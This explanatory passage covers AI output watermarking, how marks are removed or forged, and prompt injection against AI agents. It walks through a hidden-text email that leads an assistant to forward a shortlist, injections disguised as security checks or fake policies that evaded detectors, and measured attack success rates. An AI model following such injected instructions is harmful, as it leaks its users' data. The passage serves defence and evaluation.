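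To check a passage, the detector uses the key to recalculate every token's scores and averages them. Unmarked text should average close to 0.5 and marked text somewhat higher. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds, because more rounds provide more evidence per token. Thirty rounds would require drawing over a billion candidates for each token, so the software can instead calculate directly how the rounds change the token probabilities.

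Averaged over the random scores, the tournament leaves each word's chance of being chosen unchanged. Google tested this on about 20 million Gemini responses, some with the watermark and some without. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by no more than 0.02% between the two groups, well within the margin of error. On one smaller model, the tournament added 0.57% to the time needed to generate each token.

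Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the mark contains no information about the user, and each company has its own key, so Anthropic's detector cannot recognise text from another company's model. Anthropic has since extended the mark to older models. It warns that the mark may be unreliable on several of these if a developer changes settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are.

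OpenAI uses its own watermarking method, textGrain. In *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, Rijo (2026) reports that the company announced in October that it would add the watermark to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU and let developers elsewhere switch it on.

### Why short, factual and technical text carries a weak mark

A detector needs enough freely chosen words, because each one adds only a little evidence. In the green-list example, 65% of the tokens were green. At that rate z equals 0.3 × √T, which gives 4.2 for 200 tokens but only 2.1 for 50, far below the threshold.

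Watermarks are weaker in predictable text because there are fewer words to choose from. If all eight candidates in a tournament are the same word, that word wins whatever its scores. Anthropic's example is a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia* in which the next word has to be "Mathematica". Code is often just as constrained, because a different symbol could break the program, although its comments leave more room. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, also expect weaker watermarks in code than in stories.

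With the false-positive rate set at 1%, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. Rijo adds that detection was substantially lower for mathematics. These rates are lower than the 98.4% for green lists in 2023, even though that test used a far stricter threshold, but it also used a small model and a method that distorts the text, which makes detection easier. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to predict the next word with more certainty, so text watermarks may get harder to detect as models improve.

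A false-positive rate of 1% is too high to justify accusing individuals. A university that checked 10,000 essays written without AI could expect about 100 false alarms. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The company gives only approved researchers and expert organisations access to its detector.

### Marks in pixels and in starting noise

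Images are easier to mark than text because they contain millions of values that can change slightly without anyone noticing. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system, which uses two neural networks. An encoder adds the mark to a finished picture, and a matching decoder looks for it. The decoder needs only the picture it is checking, not the original or the prompt.

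Developers of such systems generally train the encoder and decoder together, applying simulated compression, cropping and similar edits to the encoder's output before passing it to the decoder. The encoder thus learns to make marks that the decoder can still find after such edits. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it with any image generator. The mark can also hold a short message, known as a payload, which might identify the model that made the picture. A longer payload or a sturdier mark requires larger changes to the pixels, which people may notice.

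Other systems add the watermark before the image exists. A diffusion model starts from a grid of random numbers and removes noise step by step to produce an image. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) describes how one scheme hides a code in the 65,536 starting numbers of Stable Diffusion XL. The scheme keeps each number's random size but sets its sign according to a secret code. Without the key, nobody can feasibly distinguish these numbers from ordinary random ones, so the watermark does not lower the image's quality.

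To find the mark, the detector runs the diffusion process backwards to estimate the starting numbers. Some of their signs come out wrong, especially if someone has edited the picture, but the code has enough redundancy to correct a limited number of errors. This method needs access to the generator, so it cannot mark a photograph or a picture that already exists.

### Google's public detector

On 7 October 2026, Google gave the public access to its SynthID Detector, a website that checks images, video and audio. Kohli (2026) announced this for Google DeepMind in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* that Google had by then marked more than 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio. Google's checks in Search, Chrome and the Gemini app were handling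 more than a million requests a day.

The site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow. Earlier checkers could each read only their own company's marks (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*), so the site is more useful. In July, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) also listed ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, as a SynthID partner, but the detector did not cover ElevenLabs at launch.

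A "not detected" result means that the site found no confident SynthID signal. The file may be a genuine photograph, it may come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID, or heavy editing may have destroyed its mark. The result is therefore little evidence that a picture is real. A positive result is stronger evidence, but *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector can, very rarely, flag a file that never had a mark. The detector also cannot distinguish a wholly generated picture from a photograph retouched with AI.

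Google gives no accuracy figures for the public site. Its 2025 tests of the version it offers to partners included ordinary changes such as compression. Under the worst of these changes, the detector found 99.72% of marks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the next best method found 83.37%. The tests did not measure how well the mark withstands deliberate attempts to remove it.

### Removing a mark

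Removing a text watermark takes little expertise. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detection rate fell to 17% once a quarter of the words had changed, though Anthropic says light editing probably leaves some of the mark in place. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that their mark would survive 200 hostile changes in a 1,000-token passage, but every token in that example started out "green", meaning it was one the watermark favors. Real marked text starts with fewer green tokens, so fewer changes would remove the mark.

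Image watermarks survive everyday editing much better, but recent attacks can remove them without visible damage. *MARKNULL* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses a public image model and needs no access to the watermark's key, detector or design. Across nine watermarking schemes, the attack reduced bit accuracy, the share of the hidden message that a decoder reads correctly, to an average of 53.14%, where guessing would score 50%.

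The attack also removed the SynthID-Image watermark from all 20 images tested. This shows that SynthID is vulnerable, but the true success rate could be well below 100%, since an attack that works on 86% of images would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding on all 20. A faster version of the attack takes half a second per image, so computing costs are unlikely to deter anyone.

A second watermark can also damage the first. In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) tested eight schemes on two collections of images by adding another mark from one of six freely available tools. When they chose the added mark to suit the first one, bit accuracy fell by 25% to 48%. Even a 25% drop matters, because some schemes cannot recover their message once accuracy falls below about 90%. Two of the eight schemes were more robust, and no single added mark pushed their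 detection rate below 50%. The study did not include SynthID.

Removing a watermark may itself leave evidence. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) trained a separate detector for each of six removal methods. At a 1% false-positive rate, every detector recognised at least 99% of the processed images. In a closer check of five methods, only one of 750 images had lost its watermark, stayed close to the original and escaped detection.

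This is encouraging for investigators who already suspect an image. It is less useful for screening everything on a social network, where a 1% false-positive rate would flag huge numbers of ordinary pictures. The detectors were also trained on examples of the methods they were meant to detect, and the study did not show that they would recognise a new one. MarkNull was not among the six, though Cao and colleagues experimented with a detector for it.

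### Forging a mark

Someone can also add a provider's watermark to content that its model did not make. A forger could make an offensive picture look like Google's output, or put an AI watermark on a genuine photograph of police violence so that people dismiss it as fake. Making a watermark harder to remove does not prevent this kind of forgery and can make it worse.

Suppose the recruitment firm sends a candidate a watermarked letter, and the candidate inserts the word "not" into one sentence, reversing its meaning. A text watermark that tolerates small edits would survive the change. A detector would correctly indicate that an AI model had helped write the letter, and a reader might blame the model for the altered sentence.

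Forging a mark on entirely new content generally requires the key, the encoder or a good imitation of the encoder. With green lists, anyone who knows how the software makes the lists can choose green words when writing, so publishing the detection method also helps forgers. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that text watermarks, including their own, are vulnerable to people who learn the pattern from samples and imitate it.

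When Bulychev and colleagues re-watermarked pictures with a mark of a different type, they could read the new message perfectly, so whoever marked a picture last could plausibly claim to have made it. They used tools that anyone can run, so the result does not show that an outsider could forge a valid SynthID mark.

Gowal and colleagues suggest giving the encoder only to trusted customers and limiting how quickly anyone can query the detector. Each new partner with an encoder adds to the risk of a leak. A provider falsely blamed for a picture could search its records for the picture, but outsiders would have to trust the provider to report the result truthfully.

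### Fragile marks

A fragile watermark breaks when someone edits the content, which reveals the alteration, whereas SynthID is designed to survive edits. Susser and colleagues similarly contrast digital signatures, which should fail after any change, with AI watermarks, which should survive many.

In one simple design, software divides a picture into small blocks. It uses a secret key to calculate a check value from each block's pixels, leaving out the last binary digit of every pixel. It then hides the check value in those last digits, which barely affect the colour. If someone replaces a face, only the blocks covering it stop matching their check values. The calculation should also include the block's position and an identifier for the picture, or a forger could move valid blocks within a picture or between pictures.

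A signed hash reveals that a file has changed, but a fragile mark can also show where. Compressing a picture during upload breaks the mark too, because it changes nearly every block. "Semi-fragile" marks tolerate mild compression and still break after larger edits, but the designer has to decide which changes count as harmless. If a picture has no readable fragile mark, the checker cannot tell whether someone destroyed the mark or the picture never had one.

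A picture could carry both a sturdy watermark, which would identify the generator, and a fragile one, which would show whether anyone had later changed the picture. SynthID provides only the sturdy kind, and Google's detector displays a warning that a file may have changed after AI made or edited it.

### What the security proofs assume

According to Goonatilake and Ateniese, an earlier paper, *Watermarks in the Sand*, gives a theoretical result suggesting that no strong watermark can be permanent. The proof assumes that an attacker can make small random changes to the content and judge whether the result is still as good as before. The attacker makes these changes repeatedly, keeping only the acceptable ones. A detector with few false alarms cannot flag most good pictures, so enough changes will eventually produce a picture without the mark.

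The attacker needs a reliable judge of quality and changes varied enough to reach many different pictures, and neither is easy to get. The final picture may also differ a lot from the original. A forger who needs a particular face in a particular place can't use a picture of someone else, even if its quality is just as high.

In October 2026, Lee and Chang examined an existing defence that uses a secret transformation to hide which changes would defeat the detector. They showed that an attacker who can send the detector a batch of test inputs can work out the transformation and reuse it against every later picture. Their own scheme adds a fresh transformation for each picture, so an attacker can learn much less about it from other pictures.

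Their theorem compares a clever attacker with someone who only adds random noise. If the clever attacker can change the starting numbers by at most σ, then

P(clever attack removes the mark) ≤ P(random noise of size √2 × σ removes it) + a negligible amount

Knowing how the scheme works and querying the detector therefore help an attacker no more than making the noise about 41% larger would. The proof assumes that the key stays secret, that standard cryptographic tools are secure, and that the attacker has limited computing power. It also assumes that the attacker chooses all the queries in advance, before receiving the picture to attack, so it does not cover someone who adjusts each query after seeing the previous answer.

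The two results are compatible because Lee and Chang limit how far the attacker can move the starting numbers, while *Watermarks in the Sand* allows any change that keeps the quality high. Replacing the wall behind a desk with an equally convincing wall could move many of those numbers a long way. The new theorem also doesn't guarantee that random noise will fail to remove the mark, so the mark still has to be made to withstand it.

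The assumption about queries matters now that the public can use detectors. Google bans automated bulk checks on its site, but Lee and Chang point out that attackers could spread the checks over many accounts, and that an open-source approximation of SynthID's detector already exists. Their theorem applies to marks in a diffusion model's starting noise and gives no guarantee for SynthID. Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security is impossible, and they aim only to make the most important attacks on their own system difficult and expensive.

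### Text that a person wrote and a model polished

Text watermarks have caused a dispute about people who write something themselves and ask a model to improve it. If Claude only corrects the punctuation, it chooses very few words, so there is probably too little evidence to detect a watermark. If it rewrites most of the sentences, the watermark may be as strong as in text it wrote from scratch. Anthropic acknowledges that its detector cannot distinguish such a rewrite from text Claude wrote from scratch.

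One reason to mark polished text anyway is that a provider cannot know whether a pasted draft is the user's own work, so an exemption for editing would be easy to abuse. Another is that the strength of the mark roughly follows how many words the model chose, which seems fairer than marking everything equally. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* welcomes the move towards transparency but warns that the move carries a risk if people lack a shared social understanding of it.

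The risk is mainly to people who use a model for language rather than ideas. Dathathri and colleagues note that ordinary AI detectors, which look for a machine-like style, may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. A watermark avoids that problem for people who write unaided. But a researcher who has Claude rewrite a paper in better English could get the same detection result as someone who had it invent the paper.

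Text that a human has reviewed can be exempt from the EU's labeling requirement, but it keeps its watermark, so a detector can still flag it. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the review must be genuine and documented.

Watermarking polished text is reasonable, but the mark doesn't prove cheating. Educational organisations can apply for access to Anthropic's detector, and some will be tempted to use it against students. A positive result would justify asking a student how they used Claude, but drafts or a conversation about the work would be better evidence of who did the thinking.

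Susser and colleagues argue that watermarks are better suited to measuring how much AI text is in circulation than to judging single documents. They compare this with testing wastewater for a disease. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site for research papers finds marks in 9% of its submissions, using a detector with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The share of marked papers is then about

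(0.09 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 10%

The site can make this estimate without accusing anyone, and a known false-positive rate does little harm because the calculation subtracts it. The estimate would still miss papers written with models whose text carries no watermark the detector can read, and it would be too low if authors' text had been edited more heavily than the passages used to measure recall.

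## Prompt injection, and training or filtering against it

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text that a model follows as an instruction while working as an agent. Watermarks and signed records apply later, to content that has already left the model. Signatures and attestation do not reveal the attack because the attacker changes nothing in the weights or on the server.

### How one email takes over an assistant

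Suppose the recruitment firm gives its agent access to the company mailbox, and a recruiter asks for a summary of the morning's applications.

1. The model calls the email tool, and the agent's software appends the new messages to the sequence of tokens that already holds the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the recruiter's request.
2. One message comes from an attacker posing as a candidate. In white text on a white background, it states that company policy requires the assistant to forward the current shortlist to an outside address first.
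3. The model runs on the whole sequence. Text that resembles a genuine instruction makes a matching tool call more likely, so the model may write a call that sends the shortlist.
4. The software carries out the call, because the agent has permission to send email.
5. The model writes the summary, and the recruiter notices nothing unusual.

The sequence contains markers that separate the system prompt, the user's request and the results of tool calls, but these are tokens like any others. Training makes the model tend to respond differently to the text after each marker, and the right wording can overcome that tendency. The model also cannot ignore every request in an email, because the recruiter needs to know that a candidate has asked to move an interview to Thursday.

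Any other text in the model's input can also carry an injection. A web page can hide instructions as an email can, and an outside developer can put them in a tool's description, which the model reads even if it never uses the tool. Some assistants also save notes for later conversations. If an injection gets the model to save a false note, the note can keep affecting its work after the recruiter has deleted the email.

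Attackers can also inject prompts through code. The AI Now Institute demonstrated an attack on agents that check other people's software for security problems. Instructions planted in the material under review could compromise the user who requested the check.

In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that closely resembles the recruitment example. A single email could make the assistant leak internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

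It is hard to say how often criminals succeed with such attacks. Victims may never see the hidden text, and companies have little reason to publicise a case. Most published success rates come from tests, so they don't measure how often anyone attempts an attack.

### How AgentDojo tests an agent

Many of these tests use a simulated workplace that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AgentDojo*. It has four environments with invented data and working tools. Each environment has a set of ordinary user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and a set of attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. AgentDojo pairs every task with every goal in the same environment:

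| Environment | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Office (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Team chat | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, put the number of pairs at over 900.

For each pair, the software puts the attacker's text in a place where an outsider could write and the agent has to look, such as the body of an email. It then runs the agent and checks what changed, using ordinary code rather than a language model because a successful injection might fool the model too. In the banking example, the code checks whether the agent paid the bill and whether any money reached the attacker.

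AgentDojo reports three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share it completes correctly with an injection present. The attack success rate is the share of pairs of user task and injection in which the attacker achieves their goal. An agent that stops working whenever it reads something odd would have a low attack success rate, but its utility under attack would also be low.

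In 2024, prompt injection attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in less than 25% of cases, and adding a detector reduced the success rate to 8%. The main attack was a fixed message instructing the agent to complete the attacker's task before the user's.

### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack, so they designed AgentDojo so that new attacks could be added. Most developers of defences kept using the attacks that came with it. A detector can score well on those by recognising their wording, but a real attacker would change the wording.

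A defence can also look effective because the model already resists the attack. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran AgentDojo's standard attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, and it succeeded only 0.3% of the time. Any defence added to that model would appear to stop this attack almost every time.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, using attackers who could adapt to them. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gave the attackers plenty of computing power and chose the attack they expected to work best against each defence.

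In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes several injections, tries each one on the defended system, scores the results and uses them to write the next batch. In the search version, a language model rewrites the most successful attempts. In the reinforcement learning version, the program also adjusts the attacking model's weights to make successful text more likely. The team separately held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

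| Defence | Method | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by its source | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| StruQ | Training on examples of injections | – | every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Preference training | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | – | over 90% each |
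| PIGuard | Detector | – | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice | – | 76% to 95% |

The tests differed from one defence to another, so the table cannot be used to rank the defences. The table does show that a low success rate for fixed attacks is very weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker. The automated attacks were also not the strongest available. On a selected set of cases, the search attack succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

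### Marking text from outside

Spotlighting marks outside text to distinguish it from the user's request and instructs the model to treat the marked text as data. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the outside text, so that the user's instruction comes last. Both add only a few tokens and work with a model whose weights the firm cannot change.

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching also leave the model unchanged. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference in the kinds of attack that worked with and without these defences. Participants in the competition produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching.

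One successful injection presented the attacker's task as a security check that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does not defend against this attack, because the model is still trying to carry out that request.

### Training a model to rank instructions

A developer can instead train the model to resist prompt injection. The instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI researchers published in 2024, ranks the system prompt above the user's request, and the request above anything a tool returns. The training examples contain conflicting instructions, and the correct answer follows the higher-ranked one.

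This makes it harder to delegate work. If a recruiter asks the agent to do everything on a shared to-do list, the instructions it needs are in a document with the lowest rank, and an agent that strictly ignored them could not do the task.

StruQ separates the request from the data with special formatting and trains the model on data containing injected commands, paired with answers that carry out only the original request. Nasr and colleagues defeated StruQ with text that imitated a system-level message. Giving some instructions priority over others backfires when the model mistakes the attacker's text for an instruction of the highest priority.

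SecAlign uses preference training. Each example has a prompt containing an injection and two possible answers. The preferred answer does what the user asked, and the rejected one follows the injected command. Training minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)])

Here Δ is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began, σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Training therefore uses examples of what to avoid as well as what to do, whereas StruQ's examples contain only the right answer.

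Meta SecAlign, a later version, let through 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 96% of the search attacks. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed collection of attacks also failed against new ones. Generating new attacks against the model throughout training helped there, but it takes more computation and protects only against the kinds of attack used.

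### Detecting hostile text

A detector scans incoming text before the agent reads it, and the software removes or blocks whatever the detector flags. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. A firm can add a detector without changing its model, and the detector will stop careless attackers who reuse published attack text.

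Injections are hard to detect because they don't always look hostile. One that got past Protect AI's detector was a note about a fake company policy that required anyone rescheduling a meeting to delete a temporary file. Companies do have rules like that, so the detector could not distinguish this one from a real policy, and flagging every such note would block a lot of ordinary email.

Existing detectors already block too much. In Ma and colleagues' tests, adding PIGuard or Protect AI's detector made agents complete a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks on every model, because the filters removed harmless text that the agents needed. The recruitment firm could lose a genuine application because the candidate had written "please forward this to the hiring manager".

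Two other detectors look for changes in a model's behaviour. Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably diverted it from the instruction, and Data Sentinel flags an injection. Nasr and colleagues evaded Data Sentinel in every case, using text that redefined the task without stopping the model from repeating the secret word.

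MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the incoming text. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this defence. Once the attacker knew how the defence worked, the rate rose to 95%, because the search found injections that took effect only in the first run.

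### A cheaper and less informed attacker

Nasr and colleagues measured a near-worst case in which the attacker had, for example, each detector's confidence score, which a stranger sending an email would not see. AutoDojo's attacker knows much less. It does not know which defence is present or exactly what the user will ask, and it learns only how many of its injections succeeded.

A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, examines the best attempts so far, suggests why they worked or failed, and writes a new one. It does this only six times for each target. Ma and colleagues used the method against ten defences and reported these attack success rates for three filters protecting GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model:

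| Filter | Standard AgentDojo attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---:|---:|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

PIGuard's 28% is well below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues reached, but it is still far from zero, and almost anyone could do six rounds of rewriting. The rate also depends on the model, and was only 4.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the same filter. Some tools that restrict an agent's actions, instead of judging the text it reads, resisted attacks better.

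The attack's success also depended on how much the user's request left to outside content. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks into three groups on this basis. In the first, the request gave every detail. In the second, it named the action but left a detail, such as the amount, to be found in a file. In the third and vaguest, it left the action itself open, as in a request to do everything on an online to-do list. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the standard attack succeeded on 87.5% of the vaguest tasks, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two groups.

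Filters did not remove this difference. AutoDojo got past PIGuard on 54.2% of the vaguest tasks and 17.3% of the fully specified ones. If the agent expects to find its instructions in a document, an attacker can add one more instruction without writing anything that looks like an attack. The recruiter can therefore reduce the risk by asking the agent to score applications against five named criteria instead of asking it to "deal with" the inbox, though this makes the agent less convenient.

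### Whether training on more attacks helps

Developers often use an automated attacker to collect successful injections and then train the agent to resist them. In an experiment from *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents trained on a bigger collection of injections were easier to hijack in three of four tests, according to *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026).

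He and colleagues ran two attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. PISmith also produced slightly more working injections than RL-Hammer against a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

The team trained each model on each collection in two ways. Supervised training had the model copy the actions that it had taken when no injection was present. Reinforcement learning let the model act for itself and rewarded the outcome. They then tried three new kinds of attack on 40 AgentDojo pairs and recorded the highest success rate among the three:

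| Model and training | RL-Hammer's collection | PISmith's larger collection |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% |

With only 40 pairs, these differences amount to few tasks. The first row compares 11 hijacked tasks with 19, and the other rows differ by only one or two tasks, one of them in the opposite direction. The pairs were also unusually hard to defend, because He and colleagues chose pairs on which simple attacks already worked against the unprotected Qwen model.

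The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that the number of successful attacks is a poor measure of how useful they are for training. It does not show that training made any agent easier to hijack than before. It also compares collections from two different programs, not a larger and a smaller collection from the same one.

The likely reason is that the attack programs repeat themselves. A program that finds a working trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, earns the same reward each time it uses that trick. Both programs include a variety check, but it measures differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that their program could satisfy the check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

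He and colleagues tested this explanation by having a language model describe how each injection worked and breaking the descriptions down into recurring strategies. They scored, from 0 to 1, how well those strategies explained a set of unseen attacks. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the early rounds. The team's own system, PIPETTE, gives the attacker an extra reward for successful injections that the known strategies do not explain, and its score reached about 0.6.

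Training also made the agents worse at ordinary work. Of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, the Llama model originally completed 40%. After training it completed between 15% and 30%, depending on the method and the collection. Qwen fell from 62% to between 49% and 61%. Part of the problem may be the reward, which in the reinforcement learning runs was

reward = U × (1 − A)

U is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's task and 0 otherwise. An agent that resists the injection but gives up on the user's task gets the same reward, zero, as one that sends the attacker the shortlist, so the reward doesn't indicate which mistake to correct.

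PIPETTE gives feedback on individual tokens and trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. According to Zorz, fixed attacks worked less than 0.5% of the time on average after this training. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for around 250 attempts succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult pairs. The trained Qwen model completed 65% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before the training. This is a better result than earlier training methods produced, but Meta SecAlign also looked strong until other people attacked it.

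### Rates for current models

Developers of the largest models train them against injection too, and Anthropic publishes success rates in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The main outside test comes from Gray Swan, a security firm. A rate means little without the number of attempts allowed:

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
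| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% |

The Gray Swan figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That is a very good result, but 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a true attack success rate of about 2%.

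Anthropic's later models appear to be at least as resistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on the external injection benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, says the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test reported.

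Opus 4.6's resistance to prompt injection depends heavily on what the agent is doing, according to figures from VentureBeat. The model withstood 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment but usually failed within 200 when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. Extra safeguards around the model reduced that failure rate from 78.6% to 57.1%. Coding results also vary with the test. Digital Applied (2026) reports attack success rates of 2.09% for the later Opus 4.8 and 0.41% for Fable 5 in a coding test that allowed 200 attempts per scenario.

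These rates don't carry over to other companies' models. In an earlier Gray Swan test, some models, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, had attack rates as high as 92%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models.

### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a success rate of 1%, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts, 63% within 100 and 95% within 300. Sending another email takes almost no effort, so even a low success rate can leave the mailbox exposed.

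Real attempts are not independent. In the earlier Gray Swan test, a single strong attack against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. At that rate, the formula predicts a 38% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and 99% in 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Attacks probably almost always fail in some situations and succeed quickly in others, so later attempts add less than the formula predicts.

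If attempts were independent, Opus 5's rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts would correspond to about 13% after 100. The true figure could be lower for the same reason, or higher against an attacker who learns from each failure.

An attacker can also send one message to many people. If an injection succeeds 1% of the time, sending it to 10,000 similar assistants would compromise 100 of them on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

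### Falling rates without a guarantee

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, The Decoder reports. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar conclusion that month. Measured attack success rates have fallen since then. On the same test with the same number of attempts, 5.5% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5.

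Language models still have no complete remedy for prompt injection like the one databases have for SQL injection. Training makes models less likely to follow injected instructions, and tests estimate how often they still do. Nasr and colleagues point out that tests can show a defence is broken but cannot prove it is robust.

The recruitment firm might accept a 2% rate for an agent that only writes summaries, since the worst result is a misleading summary that a recruiter can check against the application. The same rate would be much too high for an agent that can also send email.

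## Limiting what a manipulated agent can do

Training and filtering make prompt injections succeed less often. The recruitment firm can also limit the damage from those that succeed by using ordinary code outside the model to control which tool calls go through, whatever the model has read. An injected email might still cause the model to write a call that sends the shortlist to a stranger, but the code would block it.

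Computer security has relied on such checks since the 1970s. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) calls the component that does the checking by its traditional name, a reference monitor. A reference monitor has to check every action, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. A language model cannot meet the last requirement, because nobody can verify how it will respond to every possible text.

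### Separating the planner from the reader

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models. One plans the work and can call tools but never sees text from outside. A second model, which has no tools, reads that text.

A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. If the recruiter asks for a summary of the latest email, the planner has the controller fetch the email and store it as VAR1. The planner then has the reader summarise VAR1, and the controller stores the summary as VAR2. Finally, the planner has the controller display VAR2. The planner receives only the names of these variables, so instructions in the email never reach it. The controller can safely pass the reader's answer to the planner only if it can check that answer, for example against a fixed list of categories.

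Willison called the design "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. It also has a security flaw that became known only two years later. An injection cannot add a step to the plan, but it can make the reader return false information, which the planner then uses in its next step.

### How CaMeL follows the data

Google DeepMind published a system called CaMeL in 2025 to close this gap. The planner writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python before any tool runs. An interpreter, again ordinary software, then runs the program and calls the tools.

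*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the interpreter labels every value with its source and who may read it. The interpreter also tracks which values were derived from which others, so an address extracted from an untrusted email is untrusted too. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny".

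Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, discusses an example from DeepMind's paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. At the recruitment firm, the plan might look like this:

```
notes    = open_meeting_notes()
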